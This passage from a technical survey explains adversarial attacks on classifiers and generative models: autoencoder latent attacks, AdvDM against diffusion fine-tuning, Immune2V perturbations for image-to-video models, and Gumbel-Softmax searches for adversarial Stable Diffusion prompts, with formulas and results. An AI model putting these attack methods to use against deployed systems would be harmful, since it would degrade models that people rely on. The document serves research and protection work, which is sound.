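The standard assumption that small changes preserve an image's correct label fails for some MNIST images even within a maximum norm of 0.3, the budget that Mądry and colleagues used. Tramèr and colleagues tested several classifiers on changed images that people had relabelled. At 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, while the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of that size never gave it. The samples are small, but every robust network tested did worse than the ordinary one. In a further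 test, networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often, and even budgets below 0.1 reduced agreement somewhat.

Ordinary attacks may seldom produce such images because they follow the classifier's gradient, but a mathematical guarantee covers every image in the ball. One defence came with a correct proof that, for 87% of test images, no change within 0.4 would alter the network's correct label. For many of the altered images, however, the guaranteed label was wrong. On the 100 automatic examples at that budget, the network's output matched the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

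Tramèr and colleagues argue that no choice of ε solves the problem, because distance under the norm doesn't match people's judgments of similarity. They turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, whereas sliding a 3 sideways can change many more and leave it a 3. If ε is small enough to exclude the 5, a classifier that resists every change within ε may still fail on the shifted 3. If ε is large enough to include the shifted 3, it also includes the 5, and a classifier that resists every change within ε must label that 5 a 3.

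A distance would avoid this conflict if it put every image closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one could store a labelled example of each digit and correctly classify any new image by giving it the label of the nearest example.

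Photographs raise the same difficulty, though at larger budgets than researchers normally use. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple using a perturbation of Euclidean norm 19, although random noise of the same norm was imperceptible. They also cite work in which changes of 25 out of 255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images. Those changes are about three times the budget of 8 that Mądry and colleagues allowed, so they don't count against the assumption at that smaller budget.

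### A ball and a bell

With text, even the smallest possible edit can change the meaning. Zhang, Tang and colleagues give the example of "a red ball" and "a red bell", which differ by one letter. "A white dog" and "a white daog" also differ by one letter, but the second is an obvious typing error. A distance that counts edited letters is 1 in both cases, so no limit on that distance can allow the typing error while excluding the change from "ball" to "bell".

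If "a red ball" is changed to "a red bell", a text-to-image model that draws a bell has followed the prompt, however different the new picture is. If "a white dog" is changed to "a white daog", the model should still draw a dog, and drawing something else is an error. The picture should also change when an attack adds a second object to the prompt, so a changed picture isn't enough to show an error. Zhang, Tang and colleagues accept an altered prompt only if its CLIP similarity to the original is above a threshold, which replaces the norm ball with another model's estimate of meaning.

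*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018), an earlier attack on models that turn one text into another, used a narrower check. It ran a sentiment classifier on the altered texts to verify that their meaning had survived. Sentiment is only a small part of meaning, so this check can miss a change from "ball" to "bell", since both words are neutral.

### Two measurements for translation

In machine translation the output is a sentence, so there is no label to compare. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed that an adversarial example should keep the meaning of the source text and destroy the meaning of the translation. They measured these two effects separately.

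Let s be a similarity score between 0 and 1 for two sentences in the same language, G(x) the model's translation of x, and r a human translation of x. The measurements are:

kept = s(x, x′)

lost = [s(r, G(x)) − s(r, G(x′))] / s(r, G(x))

If the altered text gets a better translation than the original, "lost" is set to 0. Dividing by s(r, G(x)) makes the results comparable between languages that are easy to translate and those that are hard. The attack succeeds if kept + lost > 1, that is, if the translation has lost a larger share of its meaning than the source has.

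Measuring only "lost" would be a graded version of the corrupted-instance definition, because it compares the new output with the right answer for the old input. Measuring "kept" as well tests whether that answer is still right for the new input. The image definitions rely on the perturbation budget to ensure that it is.

To choose a score for s, Michel and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of sentences from 0 (completely different meaning, or one sentence is meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning, both well formed). The raters compared 900 French source sentences with their altered versions, and 1,200 English reference translations with the model's output. Two people rated each pair, and a third settled any disagreement. The researchers then compared the ratings with three automatic scores. BLEU counts matching sequences of words, METEOR also counts synonyms and words with the same stem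 as matches, and chrF counts matching sequences of characters.

| Automatic score | Correlation with people, French | Correlation with people, English |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.415 | 0.357 |
| METEOR | 0.440 | 0.478 |
| chrF | 0.586 | 0.497 |

They chose chrF, although its correlation of 0.586 with people's ratings accounts for only about a third of the variation in those ratings. In one of their own examples, two typing errors in a French sentence about July 1969 changed the translation from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969." The measured loss was 0, even though the month had disappeared.

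Michel and colleagues compared three attacks that used gradients to change up to three words. One could substitute any word, another only words with similar embeddings, and the third could only introduce typing errors, mostly by swapping letters. These are the average results for French-to-English translation with one of their models, a word-based recurrent network:

| Permitted change | Kept | Lost | Sum |
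|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| Words with similar embeddings | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| Typing errors | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

Substituting any word is the strongest attack when judged by the output alone, but it also does the most damage to the source, and its sum falls just short of 1. Across three language pairs and several models, only typing errors had an average sum consistently above 1. This result depends partly on using chrF as the score, because swapping letters leaves most of the characters it counts in place. On French sentences with typing errors, chrF's correlation with human judgments was only 0.383. The models date from 2019, so the figures are weak evidence about current translation systems, but the criterion doesn't depend on the model.

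Preserving meaning also matters in adversarial training, which pairs an altered source x′ with the reference translation of x. If x′ has a different meaning, the model learns a wrong translation. When Michel and colleagues trained only on sources with arbitrary word substitutions, the French-to-English chrF score on clean text fell from 55.7 to 53.4, and the model became slightly more vulnerable to typing errors. Training on typing errors left the clean score at 55.6 and cut the loss under that attack from 0.236 to 0.157.

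### Closeness to a concept

For images, a more recent proposal keeps the idea of closeness but drops the norm. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2024), began by rewriting the usual search as a probability distribution. Instead of minimising distance(x, x′) + c × loss(x′, t), they draw x′ at random with a probability proportional to

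exp(−distance(x, x′)) × exp(−c × loss(x′, t))

An image is likely if it is close to x and f readily labels it t. When the distance is the squared Euclidean norm, the factor for closeness is a normal distribution centred on x. This is one choice of distribution among many, and a generative model can replace it. For digits, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik trained such a model on shifted, rotated and warped copies of x. They decided themselves that these changes preserve the meaning.

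Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, replaced the single image x with a set of images of one concept, such as a particular corgi. They fine-tuned a diffusion model on the set and used its distribution as the first factor. The attack can then produce a new picture of the same dog in a different pose or place, a change too large for any useful pixel budget. If the set contains only one image, the method reduces to the earlier one.

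They tested it on 26 animals, toys and everyday objects, each with five or six photographs and 30 generated images. For each object they tried to make the classifier ResNet-50 output 30 different wrong labels, which gave 780 attempts. The attack succeeded in 97.8% of them, compared with 59.2% for the single-image version. Those rates are for the best of ten samples, and with one sample per attempt they were 81.4% and 26.0%. The advantage was much smaller on classifiers that the attack hadn't used. At best, another classifier ranked the target label among its top five for 11.5% of the images.

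Searching a set of varied pictures of a corgi, rather than the neighbourhood of one photograph, helps because the larger set overlaps more with the images that f mislabels. But someone has to decide what the concept is. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues call a concept "inherently abstract and subjective" and leave the choice to the user, who supplies the images. The same photographs could represent one particular corgi, corgis in general or dogs in general. An output showing a different corgi would preserve the meaning in the last two cases but not the first.

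The fine-tuned model can also produce images that don't show the concept, so the output still needs checking. In a user study, images from the more cautious version of the attack scored 0.97 for similarity to the original, compared with 0.80 for the single-image method. The ranking was reversed for CLIP similarity, with scores of 0.83 and 0.86 respectively.

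## Perturbing an image that a generative model takes as input

Some generative models take a picture from the user as input. An autoencoder rebuilds the picture, an editing model alters it, and an image-to-video model animates it. The clean input x is a list of pixel values, as it is for a classifier, so the attacker can measure closeness with the same norms. Only the test applied to the output has to change, because these models return a picture or a video instead of a label.

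### Rebuilding the wrong picture

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image x into a short list of numbers called its code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an image, so G(x) = dec(enc(x)). Training adjusts both parts until G(x) looks like x. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder returns a normal distribution over codes and the decoder receives a random sample from it, so G(x) can differ slightly each time for the same x.

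A two-pixel example shows how a small change to an autoencoder's input can cause a large change in its output. Suppose both pixels are equally bright in every training image, so one number is enough for the code. The encoder might compute it as 3x₁ − 2x₂, and the decoder might copy it into both pixels. This autoencoder rebuilds every training image perfectly, because 3b − 2b = b for any brightness b. If an attacker changes (0.50, 0.50) to (0.58, 0.42), the code rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the decoder returns (0.90, 0.90). Changing each input pixel by 0.08 has changed each output pixel by 0.40. Training doesn't prevent this, because no training image has unequal pixels.

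Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, looked for such changes in real autoencoders. They picked an original image x and a target image v, and searched for an x′ close to x that the autoencoder would rebuild as v. Minimising the distance between G(x′) and v only blurred the output. They had more success when they matched the codes:

minimise D(enc(x′), enc(v)) + c‖x′ − x‖, subject to x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

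For an ordinary autoencoder, D is the Euclidean distance between the two codes. For a VAE it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

Szegedy and colleagues could tune the weight c until the classifier's label only just changed. The image an autoencoder rebuilds can lie anywhere between the original and the target, so there is no such point. Tabacof and colleagues therefore reported the whole trade-off. They ran the attack with 100 values of c on each of 25 random pairs of images from MNIST and 25 from SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

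Perturbations of the size that fools a classifier barely changed the rebuilt images. With larger perturbations, the output's similarity to the target rose roughly in proportion to the distortion of the input until the codes matched, after which further distortion did not increase it. In the two-pixel autoencoder, likewise, halving the perturbation to 0.04 per pixel moves the output half as far, to 0.70. For some pairs, an intermediate c gave an x′ that still resembled x and an output that approached v. VAEs were slightly harder to attack than ordinary autoencoders.

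Tabacof and colleagues ran the same protocol on classifiers, where the score for the wrong label jumped suddenly as the distortion grew. When they converted the scores to log-odds, which largely undoes the softmax, the increase was nearly linear. This suggests that classifiers, like autoencoders, respond gradually to a perturbation, and that attacks on classifiers succeed suddenly because of the final conversion to scores and a label.

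### Three losses for the same target

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, restored the yes-or-no test by adding a judge. They imagined two people who save bandwidth by sending each other codes instead of images. An attacker publishes a picture of a kitten, the sender encodes it, and the receiver's decoder produces a request to pay money into the attacker's account. In the notation used here, the attacker's problem is:

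minimise ‖x′ − x‖, subject to h(G(x′)) = t

This is Szegedy and colleagues' targeted problem with f(x′) replaced by h(G(x′)). It assumes that G normally preserves the label, so that an unperturbed 7 comes back as a 7. The label could also describe something other than the digit's identity, such as the handwriting, which a forger might prefer to change while keeping the digit the same.

Kos and colleagues replaced the constraint with a loss, as Szegedy and colleagues had done, and compared three choices:

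- **Classifier attack.** The attacker trains a classifier on the codes, with the autoencoder's parameters fixed, and lowers its cross-entropy for the label t.
- **Reconstruction attack.** The attacker uses the VAE's own training loss. One term of that loss normally compares G(x) with x, and the attacker makes it compare G(x′) with G(v), where v is a target image with label t.
- **Latent attack.** The attacker minimises ‖enc(x′) − enc(v)‖₂, much as Tabacof and colleagues did. In one version, the average code of many images with label t takes the place of enc(v).

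Unlike the other two attacks, the reconstruction attack has to run the decoder at every step. On MNIST, it took 734 seconds to make 1,000 adversarial examples, compared with 277 for the classifier attack and 236 for the latent attack.

Kos and colleagues scored the results by encoding the rebuilt image again and applying the classifier to the new code. The judge h is therefore the classifier that the first attack targets, but it labels G(x′) instead of x′. They counted how often the label differed from the original label and how often it was t. They attacked a VAE-GAN, which is a VAE trained together with a second network that learns to tell real images from rebuilt ones. The table gives the share of attempts in which h output the target digit, as a range across the nine other digits that the attack started from.

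| Target digit | Classifier attack | Latent attack, one target image | Latent attack, average code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29–90% | 100% | 96–100% |
| 4 | 0% | 76–98% | 54–100% |
| 8 | 0–12% | 0% | 12–100% |

The classifier attack shows that an attack can succeed on an indirect target without producing the intended output. It made the attached classifier give x′ the target label almost every time, although that classifier was 98% accurate on clean digits. But when the target was 4, the rebuilt image never passed the test, and most of the outputs looked like a 5. Kos and colleagues noticed that the classifier confidently labels codes far from any that real images produce, and the decoder can't turn such codes into plausible digits.

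The zeros for target 8 in the middle column have a different cause. When the attack started from a 0, the judge's label never changed, and when it started from any other digit, the label always changed but never to 8. One would expect this if the judge classified the rebuilt target image itself as a 0. If so, the attack worked as designed, and the result comes from an unlucky choice of v.

These attacks needed fairly large perturbations. On MNIST, the root mean square change per pixel was 0.105 for the latent attack, 0.120 for the classifier attack and 0.131 for the reconstruction attack. Szegedy and colleagues needed only about 0.06 to fool two small networks. The comparison is rough because the searches and models differ, but it is consistent with Tabacof and colleagues' finding that autoencoders are harder to attack. Random noise of similar size didn't noticeably change the rebuilt digits.

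When Tabacof and colleagues aimed at the output directly, they obtained only blur. The reconstruction attack of Kos and colleagues also aims at the output, and on MNIST it did about as well as their latent attack. Their results on SVHN were closer to those of Tabacof and colleagues. About 85 of 100 images came back as convincing zeros after the latent attack, and about 5 of 100 after the reconstruction attack. Part of that gap may come from the size of the perturbations, whose average Euclidean norm was 2.80 for the latent attack and 2.36 for the reconstruction attack. Kos and colleagues found no setting at which the classifier attack worked on SVHN.

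The perturbations sometimes changed which digit the input itself appeared to show. Kos and colleagues printed 12 SVHN examples from the latent attack, and the autoencoder reconstructed 11 of them as zeros. Two of the 12 altered inputs looked like zeros, and two more could pass for either the original digit or a zero. Reconstructing such an image as a zero is not a mistake, but the judge labels only the output and counts the attack as a success.

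Faces have no natural list of labels, so for CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, Kos and colleagues compared the reconstructed faces with the target by eye. Most matched it well, and the reconstruction attack gave the better results on this dataset.

Some defences for classifiers pass each image through a generative model before labelling it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* cites the attacks of Kos and colleagues as a reason not to assume that the generative model is robust.

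### The expected denoising loss

Diffusion models can also learn from supplied images. In textual inversion, a user provides a few pictures that share an object or an artist's style, and a program searches for an embedding of a new word, S*, that helps the model denoise them. The prompt "A photo of S*" then produces new pictures of the object. An attacker perturbs the supplied pictures to try to make the program learn a useless embedding for S*.

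In *Adversarial Example Does Good*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) adapted the fixed-budget problem from classifiers to diffusion models. They defined an adversarial example as the x′ within distance ε of x to which the model assigns the lowest probability. This definition doesn't involve a label or a generated image. Computing the probability would require summing over every sequence of noisy images that could lead to x′, which isn't practical, so they used the training loss instead.

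That loss measures how well the network predicts noise that the training program has mixed into an image. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, explain that the program can produce the noisy image for any step τ in a single calculation:

noisy image = √a × x + √(1 − a) × z

Here z is noise drawn from a normal distribution, and a falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. With a = 0.64, for example, a pixel of 0.5 and a noise value of 1 give 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. The loss is the squared distance between z and the network's prediction of z, and Gu (2024), in *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI*, writes the training objective as its average over images, noise and steps. The attacker keeps the network fixed and solves the opposite problem for one image:

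maximise the average over z and τ of ‖z − prediction(noisy image, τ)‖²

subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The program now makes the noisy image from x′. In a latent diffusion model, it first encodes x′ into the latent grid, then adds the noise there.

The loss that Liang and colleagues derive is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to an image. Training lowers this bound, which limits how large the negative logarithm can be. The attack raises the bound, but the quantity below it need not rise too, so a higher loss doesn't prove that the model assigns x′ a lower probability. Testing whether the attack works requires looking at what the model generates.

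The attacker maximises an average because an image's denoising loss depends on the step and the noise z. The image is almost clean at an early step and almost pure noise at a late one, so the network makes different errors on it. Whoever later trains on the image will draw steps and noise that the attacker can't know in advance, and a perturbation that raises the loss for one draw may do little for the next.

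The attacker can't compute the average exactly, because z has infinitely many possible values. But the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate the gradient from a few random draws. Liang and colleagues' method, AdvDM, uses projected gradient descent and draws a new z and τ at every step, with a step size of 1/255 and a budget of 8/255. With 40 steps, it took 6.3 seconds per image.

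Taking the sign at each step makes the estimate less exact. Suppose that, over three draws, the loss changes with a pixel's brightness at rates of 5, −1 and −1. The average is 1, so the attacker should brighten the pixel, but AdvDM would brighten it once and darken it twice. The method follows the most common sign, which usually, but not always, matches the sign of the average.

### Measuring what the model learned

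Liang and colleagues tested AdvDM on photographs from LSUN, a large image collection. They divided the photographs into groups of five, learned a word from each group by textual inversion, and generated 50 images per word. They then measured how well the generated images matched real ones, using Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and precision. FID compares the statistics of the two sets in an image classifier's feature space, and is higher when they differ more. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones. A successful attack raises FID and lowers precision.

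This comparison used photographs of aeroplanes, with the same budget for every method:

| Perturbation | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.19 | 0.547 |
| Designed to fool an image classifier | 56.89 | 0.306 |
| Denoising loss without repeated sampling | 164.38 | 0.042 |
| Denoising loss with repeated sampling (AdvDM) | 186.05 | 0.037 |
| Largest change to the latent grid | 175.34 | 0.023 |

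Repeated sampling helped, but most of the effect occurred without it. More steps also helped, raising FID from 123 after 10 steps to 186 after 40 and 212 after 1,000. Part of the gain between 10 and 40 steps probably does not come from averaging, because a pixel that moves by 1/255 at a time needs at least eight steps to reach its perturbation limit.

The last row is an untargeted version of the latent attack, which pushes enc(x′) as far as possible from enc(x). Kos and colleagues had tried this on autoencoders and found that it usually failed, because they penalised the size of the perturbation instead of capping it, and the distance between codes could grow without limit and outweigh the penalty. A fixed cap avoids this problem. The latent attack did slightly better than AdvDM by precision, but Liang and colleagues preferred AdvDM after looking at the pictures, because the latent attack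 mostly added noise to the background while AdvDM changed the shapes and colours of the aeroplanes.

FID and precision can disagree about whether an attack has worked. With a budget of 2/255, FID was 54.5, against 54.0 for clean photographs, but precision fell from 0.659 to 0.295. At 4/255 both showed a clear effect, with an FID of 117 and a precision of 0.09. The smallest budget at which an attack succeeds depends on the model and the image, as it does with a classifier, but here it also depends on which measure and threshold the researcher chooses.

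### When the attacker is the owner of the picture

Liang and colleagues used adversarial perturbations to protect artists, whereas in most of the attacks described so far, the person who perturbs the input wants to harm whoever relies on the model. An artist perturbs her paintings before publishing them, so that someone who trains a model on them can't imitate her style. She is technically the attacker, and her attack succeeds if the imitation is garbled. In one test, Liang and colleagues perturbed 20 paintings by each of 10 artists, and the images that the model generated from them were clearly different in style from the artist's work.

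An artist who perturbs a painting to protect it must keep it looking the same to people, just as an attack on a classifier assumes that the correct label is unchanged. Otherwise she has damaged the work she wanted to protect. Her task is harder than attacking a fixed classifier, because she doesn't choose the model or how others will train it. Liang and colleagues tried their perturbed paintings on a commercial service whose models they couldn't inspect. The generated pictures still had chaotic textures, though the effect was weaker than on the model they had used to compute the perturbation.

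In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) later tested three protection tools and found that none reliably prevented imitation. They also found that artists are at an inherent disadvantage because they have to publish before the imitator chooses a method.

### From a still picture to a video

Researchers have since applied the same idea to models that turn a photograph and a prompt into a video, which someone could use to make a deepfake of a person from a single picture. In *Immune2V*, Long, Kara and colleagues (2026) looked for a perturbation within a maximum-norm limit that would severely degrade the video. In their main tests, on the openly available model Wan 2.1, perturbations designed for still-image models had little lasting effect.

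The model treats the photograph as the first frame of a video and leaves the remaining frames blank. Its encoder turns this sequence into latent segments, each of which depends only on the current and earlier frames. The perturbation strongly affects the first segment but hardly affects the later ones, so the video soon recovers. The gradient weakens in the same way, so it gives the search little information about the later frames. Long and colleagues therefore built a target video that repeats one other image in every frame, encoded it, and minimised the total distance between its segments and those of the perturbed photograph.

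The second obstacle is the prompt. The model also computes embeddings of the photograph and the prompt, and uses both in every layer of the denoising network. A prompt that correctly describes the photograph steers the damaged video back towards a sensible one, but a contradictory prompt makes the damage worse. When Long and colleagues combined a picture of a swan with a prompt about a dragon, the video clearly resembled neither.

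Their semantic objective tries to produce that failure with an ordinary prompt. They first run the model on the clean photograph x with an unrelated prompt, such as one about a firework, and save the noisy latents along the way. They then pick one of these latents at random and feed it into the first three blocks of the denoising network twice, once with x and the unrelated prompt, and once with x′ and a prompt that fits the photograph. The search adjusts x′ to bring the two sets of internal features together:

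minimise the average over steps of ‖features(x′, fitting prompt) − features(x, unrelated prompt)‖

The model's own features from a failed run thus replace the target label t. The attacker doesn't have to describe the video that should result, and the unrelated prompt serves only to make the run fail. However, a low value of this objective doesn't establish that the attack succeeded. The features in three early blocks might match while the finished video still looks fine, so the video needs a separate test.

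Long and colleagues compared videos made from 50 images. Subject consistency measures how similar the main subject looks from frame to frame, motion smoothness measures how well another model can predict the frames in between, and the aesthetic score is an automatic rating of visual quality. Lower values mean a more effective attack. They adapted PhotoGuard, an earlier protection for still images, to the video encoder.

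| Photograph | Subject consistency | Motion smoothness | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.88 | 96.26 | 5.24 |
| Random noise | 95.49 | 96.58 | 5.27 |
| PhotoGuard, adapted | 93.63 | 95.44 | 4.78 |
| Immune2V | 91.71 | 93.42 | 4.35 |

Immune2V had the largest effect on all three, but the averages moved by only a few points. The encoder objective accounts for most of the change. With the encoder objective alone, subject consistency was 92.12 and motion smoothness was 94.04, compared with 93.68 and 94.27 with the semantic objective alone. Adding the semantic objective to the encoder objective had a clearer effect on the aesthetic score, which fell from 4.87 to 4.36. Long and colleagues also tracked how far the emerging picture was from the one that the clean photograph would have produced. This distance shrank by about 0.010 per denoising step with the encoder objective alone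 and by about 0.007 with both objectives, so the semantic objective slowed the recovery but did not stop it.

An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also judged which video was worse in pairs made from 30 of the images. It chose the Immune2V video as the worse match to the prompt in 87% of comparisons with clean photographs, but in 60% (18 of 30) of comparisons with random noise. Choosing at random would pick Immune2V at least 18 times about 18% of the time. The evidence on motion is stronger, since Gemini judged the Immune2V video's motion less natural in 90% of comparisons with random noise and 70% of those with the adapted PhotoGuard.

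These results required a budget of 32/255, four times the one that Liang and colleagues used for still images. At 8/255, motion smoothness was 95.72, close to the clean value of 96.26, and the videos matched their prompts no worse than those made from clean photographs. At 64/255 the videos were more distorted, but the photograph also had noticeable artefacts. Long and colleagues chose 32/255 as a compromise and describe the perturbation as imperceptible. The norm alone doesn't establish this, because smaller changes, of 25/255, misled people about small photographs in work that Tramèr and colleagues cite. The Immune2V perturbation may well be less noticeable, since it has a different aim and the photographs are larger, but people would need to look at the altered photographs to confirm this.

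## Reading a label off the generated image

Kos and colleagues tested an autoencoder's output by running a classifier on it, and the same test works when the input is a prompt. *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this test to attack Stable Diffusion, and its definition of an attack very closely follows the one for classifiers.

Their attack starts from a clean prompt x such as "A photo of a silver salmon". The generator G makes a picture, and CLIP, as the judge h, gives the picture one of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Together, G and h form a classifier of prompts:

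f(x) = h(G(x, z))

Its input is a text and its output is a label. If the noise z is fixed, the same prompt always gets the same label. The correct label y is the object that the prompt names, so nobody has to look at a picture to find it. The attacker's problem is:

maximise ℓ(y, h(G(x′, z))), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ξ

Here ℓ is the loss for the label y, d is a distance between two texts, and ξ is the budget. The attack succeeds if h(G(x′, z)) ≠ y. This is the fixed-budget problem from image classification, with a prompt in place of the image. It falls under the corrupted-instance definition because it compares the new output with the label of the clean prompt.

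Two parts of the image attack have no direct equivalent for text. An attacker can brighten a pixel by 0.01, but no word is 0.01 away from "feather", so the search can't proceed in small steps. Text also has no universally accepted norm for measuring closeness.

### Making the choice of words differentiable

Du and colleagues searched over a table of numbers, ω, instead of over words. The table has a row for each position in the prompt and a column for each word in the vocabulary, and each entry is a score for putting that word in that position. If the program simply picked the word with the highest score, a small change in a score would usually change nothing, and the gradient would be zero. The Gumbel-Softmax replaces the pick with a set of weights that add up to 1. In each row, the weight of word i is:

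exp((ωᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / (the sum of the same expression over all words)

The gᵢ are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, and τ is the temperature. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, "feather", "lizard" and "knife", with scores 2, 1 and 0. Without the random numbers, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.25, "feather" gets 0.98 and "lizard" gets nearly all the rest. The program multiplies each word's vector by its weight and passes the sum to the text encoder. At a low temperature this sum is almost exactly the vector for "feather", but it still changes smoothly with the scores, so it has a gradient.

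The random numbers make the choice vary between draws. In the example, "feather" gets the largest weight in 67% of draws, "lizard" in 24% and "knife" in 9%. The table ω therefore describes a probability distribution over prompts, and the search can try several words before it settles on one.

The program computes the gradient by working back from CLIP's scores through the image decoder, the denoising steps and the text encoder. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say the main difficulty of the approach is how much computation this takes.

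### The margin loss and its direction

The loss is an untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's margin loss:

loss = max(0, score for y − highest other score + κ)

Suppose κ = 1 and CLIP scores the picture 24 for "silver salmon" and 22 for the runner-up. The loss is then 24 − 22 + 1 = 3. If the attacker changes the prompt so that the scores become 21 and 23, the sum is 21 − 23 + 1 = −1 and the loss is 0. Further changes to the prompt can't lower the loss, because another label already leads by more than the required margin.

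Du and colleagues set κ to 30. In their plots, CLIP's similarity scores lie between roughly 12 and 30. If the loss uses the same scale, no label can realistically lead by 30, and the two pictures in the example would have losses of 32 and 28. The search would therefore keep pushing the score for "silver salmon" down long after the label had changed. Making the picture worse is one way to lower that score, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that low-quality images are in effect one of the attack's objectives.

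The attacker has to lower this loss, although the problem as first stated was to maximise one. Du and colleagues write "max" in front of the margin loss in their overall objective, but their algorithm uses gradient descent. Descent is correct because raising the margin loss would make the picture look more like a salmon.

In their survey, Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe the method as projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy for the clean picture's label. The algorithm in the original paper has no projection, uses the margin loss, and takes the label from the prompt. The source of the label affects which attacks count as successes. Suppose CLIP labels the clean picture of a salmon "tench" and the picture from the altered prompt "silver salmon". Under the survey's description, the attack succeeds because the label has changed, but under the original algorithm it fails because the new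 label matches the one in the prompt.

### Keeping the altered prompt close

Three devices replace the norm. The strictest is a mask that protects the class noun. Each time the program draws a new prompt, it puts the original noun back in its position, so "silver salmon" stays in the prompt. The attack may still replace the other words or add new ones.

The other two devices are penalties. For the fluency penalty, a language model predicts each word of the altered prompt from the words before it. The penalty is the cross-entropy between the attack's word weights and these predictions, so it is smaller for words that fit the preceding text.

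The similarity penalty uses BERTScore, which compares the vectors that a language model computes for the words of two texts. BERTScore matches each word of the clean prompt with the most similar word of the altered one, then averages these similarities, giving rare words more weight. For example, if two words have weights of 0.3 and 0.7 and their best matches have similarities of 1.0 and 0.8, the score is 0.86. The penalty is 1 minus the score, or 0.14.

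Du and colleagues added both penalties to the margin loss, each with its own weight. Their search therefore doesn't use the budget ξ from their definition, and it never rejects a prompt for being too far from x. Szegedy and colleagues also used a weighted penalty, but they searched for the weight that gave the smallest perturbation.

As the equations stand, the similarity penalty also has no effect when the attack only appends words. The word vectors come from a model that processes text from left to right, so the vectors of the original words don't depend on what follows them. In "A photo of a silver salmon and a feather", every word of the clean prompt still matches itself perfectly. Any other ending would get the same similarity score, so only the fluency penalty limits which words the attack adds.

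The full attack has two stages. In the search stage, the program repeats these steps 100 times: draw a prompt from ω, restore the noun, generate a picture, score it with CLIP, and adjust ω to lower the total loss. In the sampling stage, it keeps ω fixed, draws 100 prompts from it, and generates one picture from each. It saves the prompts whose pictures CLIP doesn't label y, so a single search can yield many adversarial prompts.

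### Success rates and baselines

Du and colleagues ran the attack on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with a short and a long clean prompt for each. Each short prompt was "A photo of" followed by the class name. GPT-4 wrote the long prompts, which describe the object in up to 77 tokens, and people checked that each description was correct and contained the class noun. The success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the 1,000 classes. For comparison, the researchers also ran a random attack, which changed the prompts without a search. Text similarity is the CLIP similarity between the clean and altered prompts.

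| Prompts | Attack | Success rate | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Random | 79.2% | 0.69 |
| Short | Du and colleagues | 91.1% | 0.7227 |
| Long | Random | 41.4% | 0.94 |
| Long | Du and colleagues | 81.2% | 0.8364 |

Short prompts hardly need an optimised attack, since random changes already succeed on four classes out of five. Optimisation seems to matter much more for long prompts, where it nearly doubles the success rate. But the random attack also changed the long prompts less, which could explain part of the difference.

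The supplement to the paper has results that help to separate these two effects. All of them are for long prompts.

| Version of the attack | Success rate | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (100 search steps, both penalties) | 81.2% | 0.84 |
| 50 search steps | 68.7% | 0.97 |
| 150 search steps | 67.2% | 0.82 |
| No penalties | 91.3% | 0.37 |
| Fluency penalty only | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Similarity penalty only | 89.8% | 0.51 |
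| Standard, with a different sampler (DPM-Solver) | 76.5% | 0.88 |

After 50 steps, the search's altered prompts were closer to the clean ones than the random attack's were, but they succeeded 68.7% of the time, compared with 41.4% for the random attack. The search is therefore finding more damaging words, not just changing more of them. Du and colleagues attribute the lower success rate after 150 steps to overfitting.

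The penalties lower the success rate by about ten percentage points. Without them, the similarity falls to 0.37, and the attack is hardly searching near x any more. The fluency penalty does more to keep the prompts close than the penalty designed to measure similarity.

Some of the successes would have occurred without an attack, because CLIP also mislabelled 18.0% of the pictures generated from clean short prompts and 21.2% of those from clean long ones. Du and colleagues therefore repeated the test with three classifiers and counted an attack as a failure if any of them still recognised the object. The success rates changed little, at 91.1% for short prompts and 81.8% for long ones.

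They also gave some of the prompts to DALL·E 2 and Midjourney, whose parameters they couldn't inspect. They printed the resulting pictures, including Midjourney's for "a photo of a zebra and a giraffe" and DALL·E 2's for "a photo of a howler monkey and a snake", but didn't report a success rate. The pictures show that some adversarial prompts transfer to other models, but not how often.

A wrong label from the chain h(G(x′, z)) doesn't show whether the generator or the classifier failed. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (2024) uses the same chain to attack the classifier, searching for prompts whose pictures it mislabels. Over ten kinds of animal, the attack succeeded 84.7% of the time on average against classifiers trained on ImageNet, compared with 36.5% for random prompts and 4.1% for clean ones. Both this attack and that of Du and colleagues count a mismatch between the prompt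 and the label as a success, but here the generator drew the animal and the classifier missed it, while in Du and colleagues' attack the classifier was right and the generator failed to draw the object.

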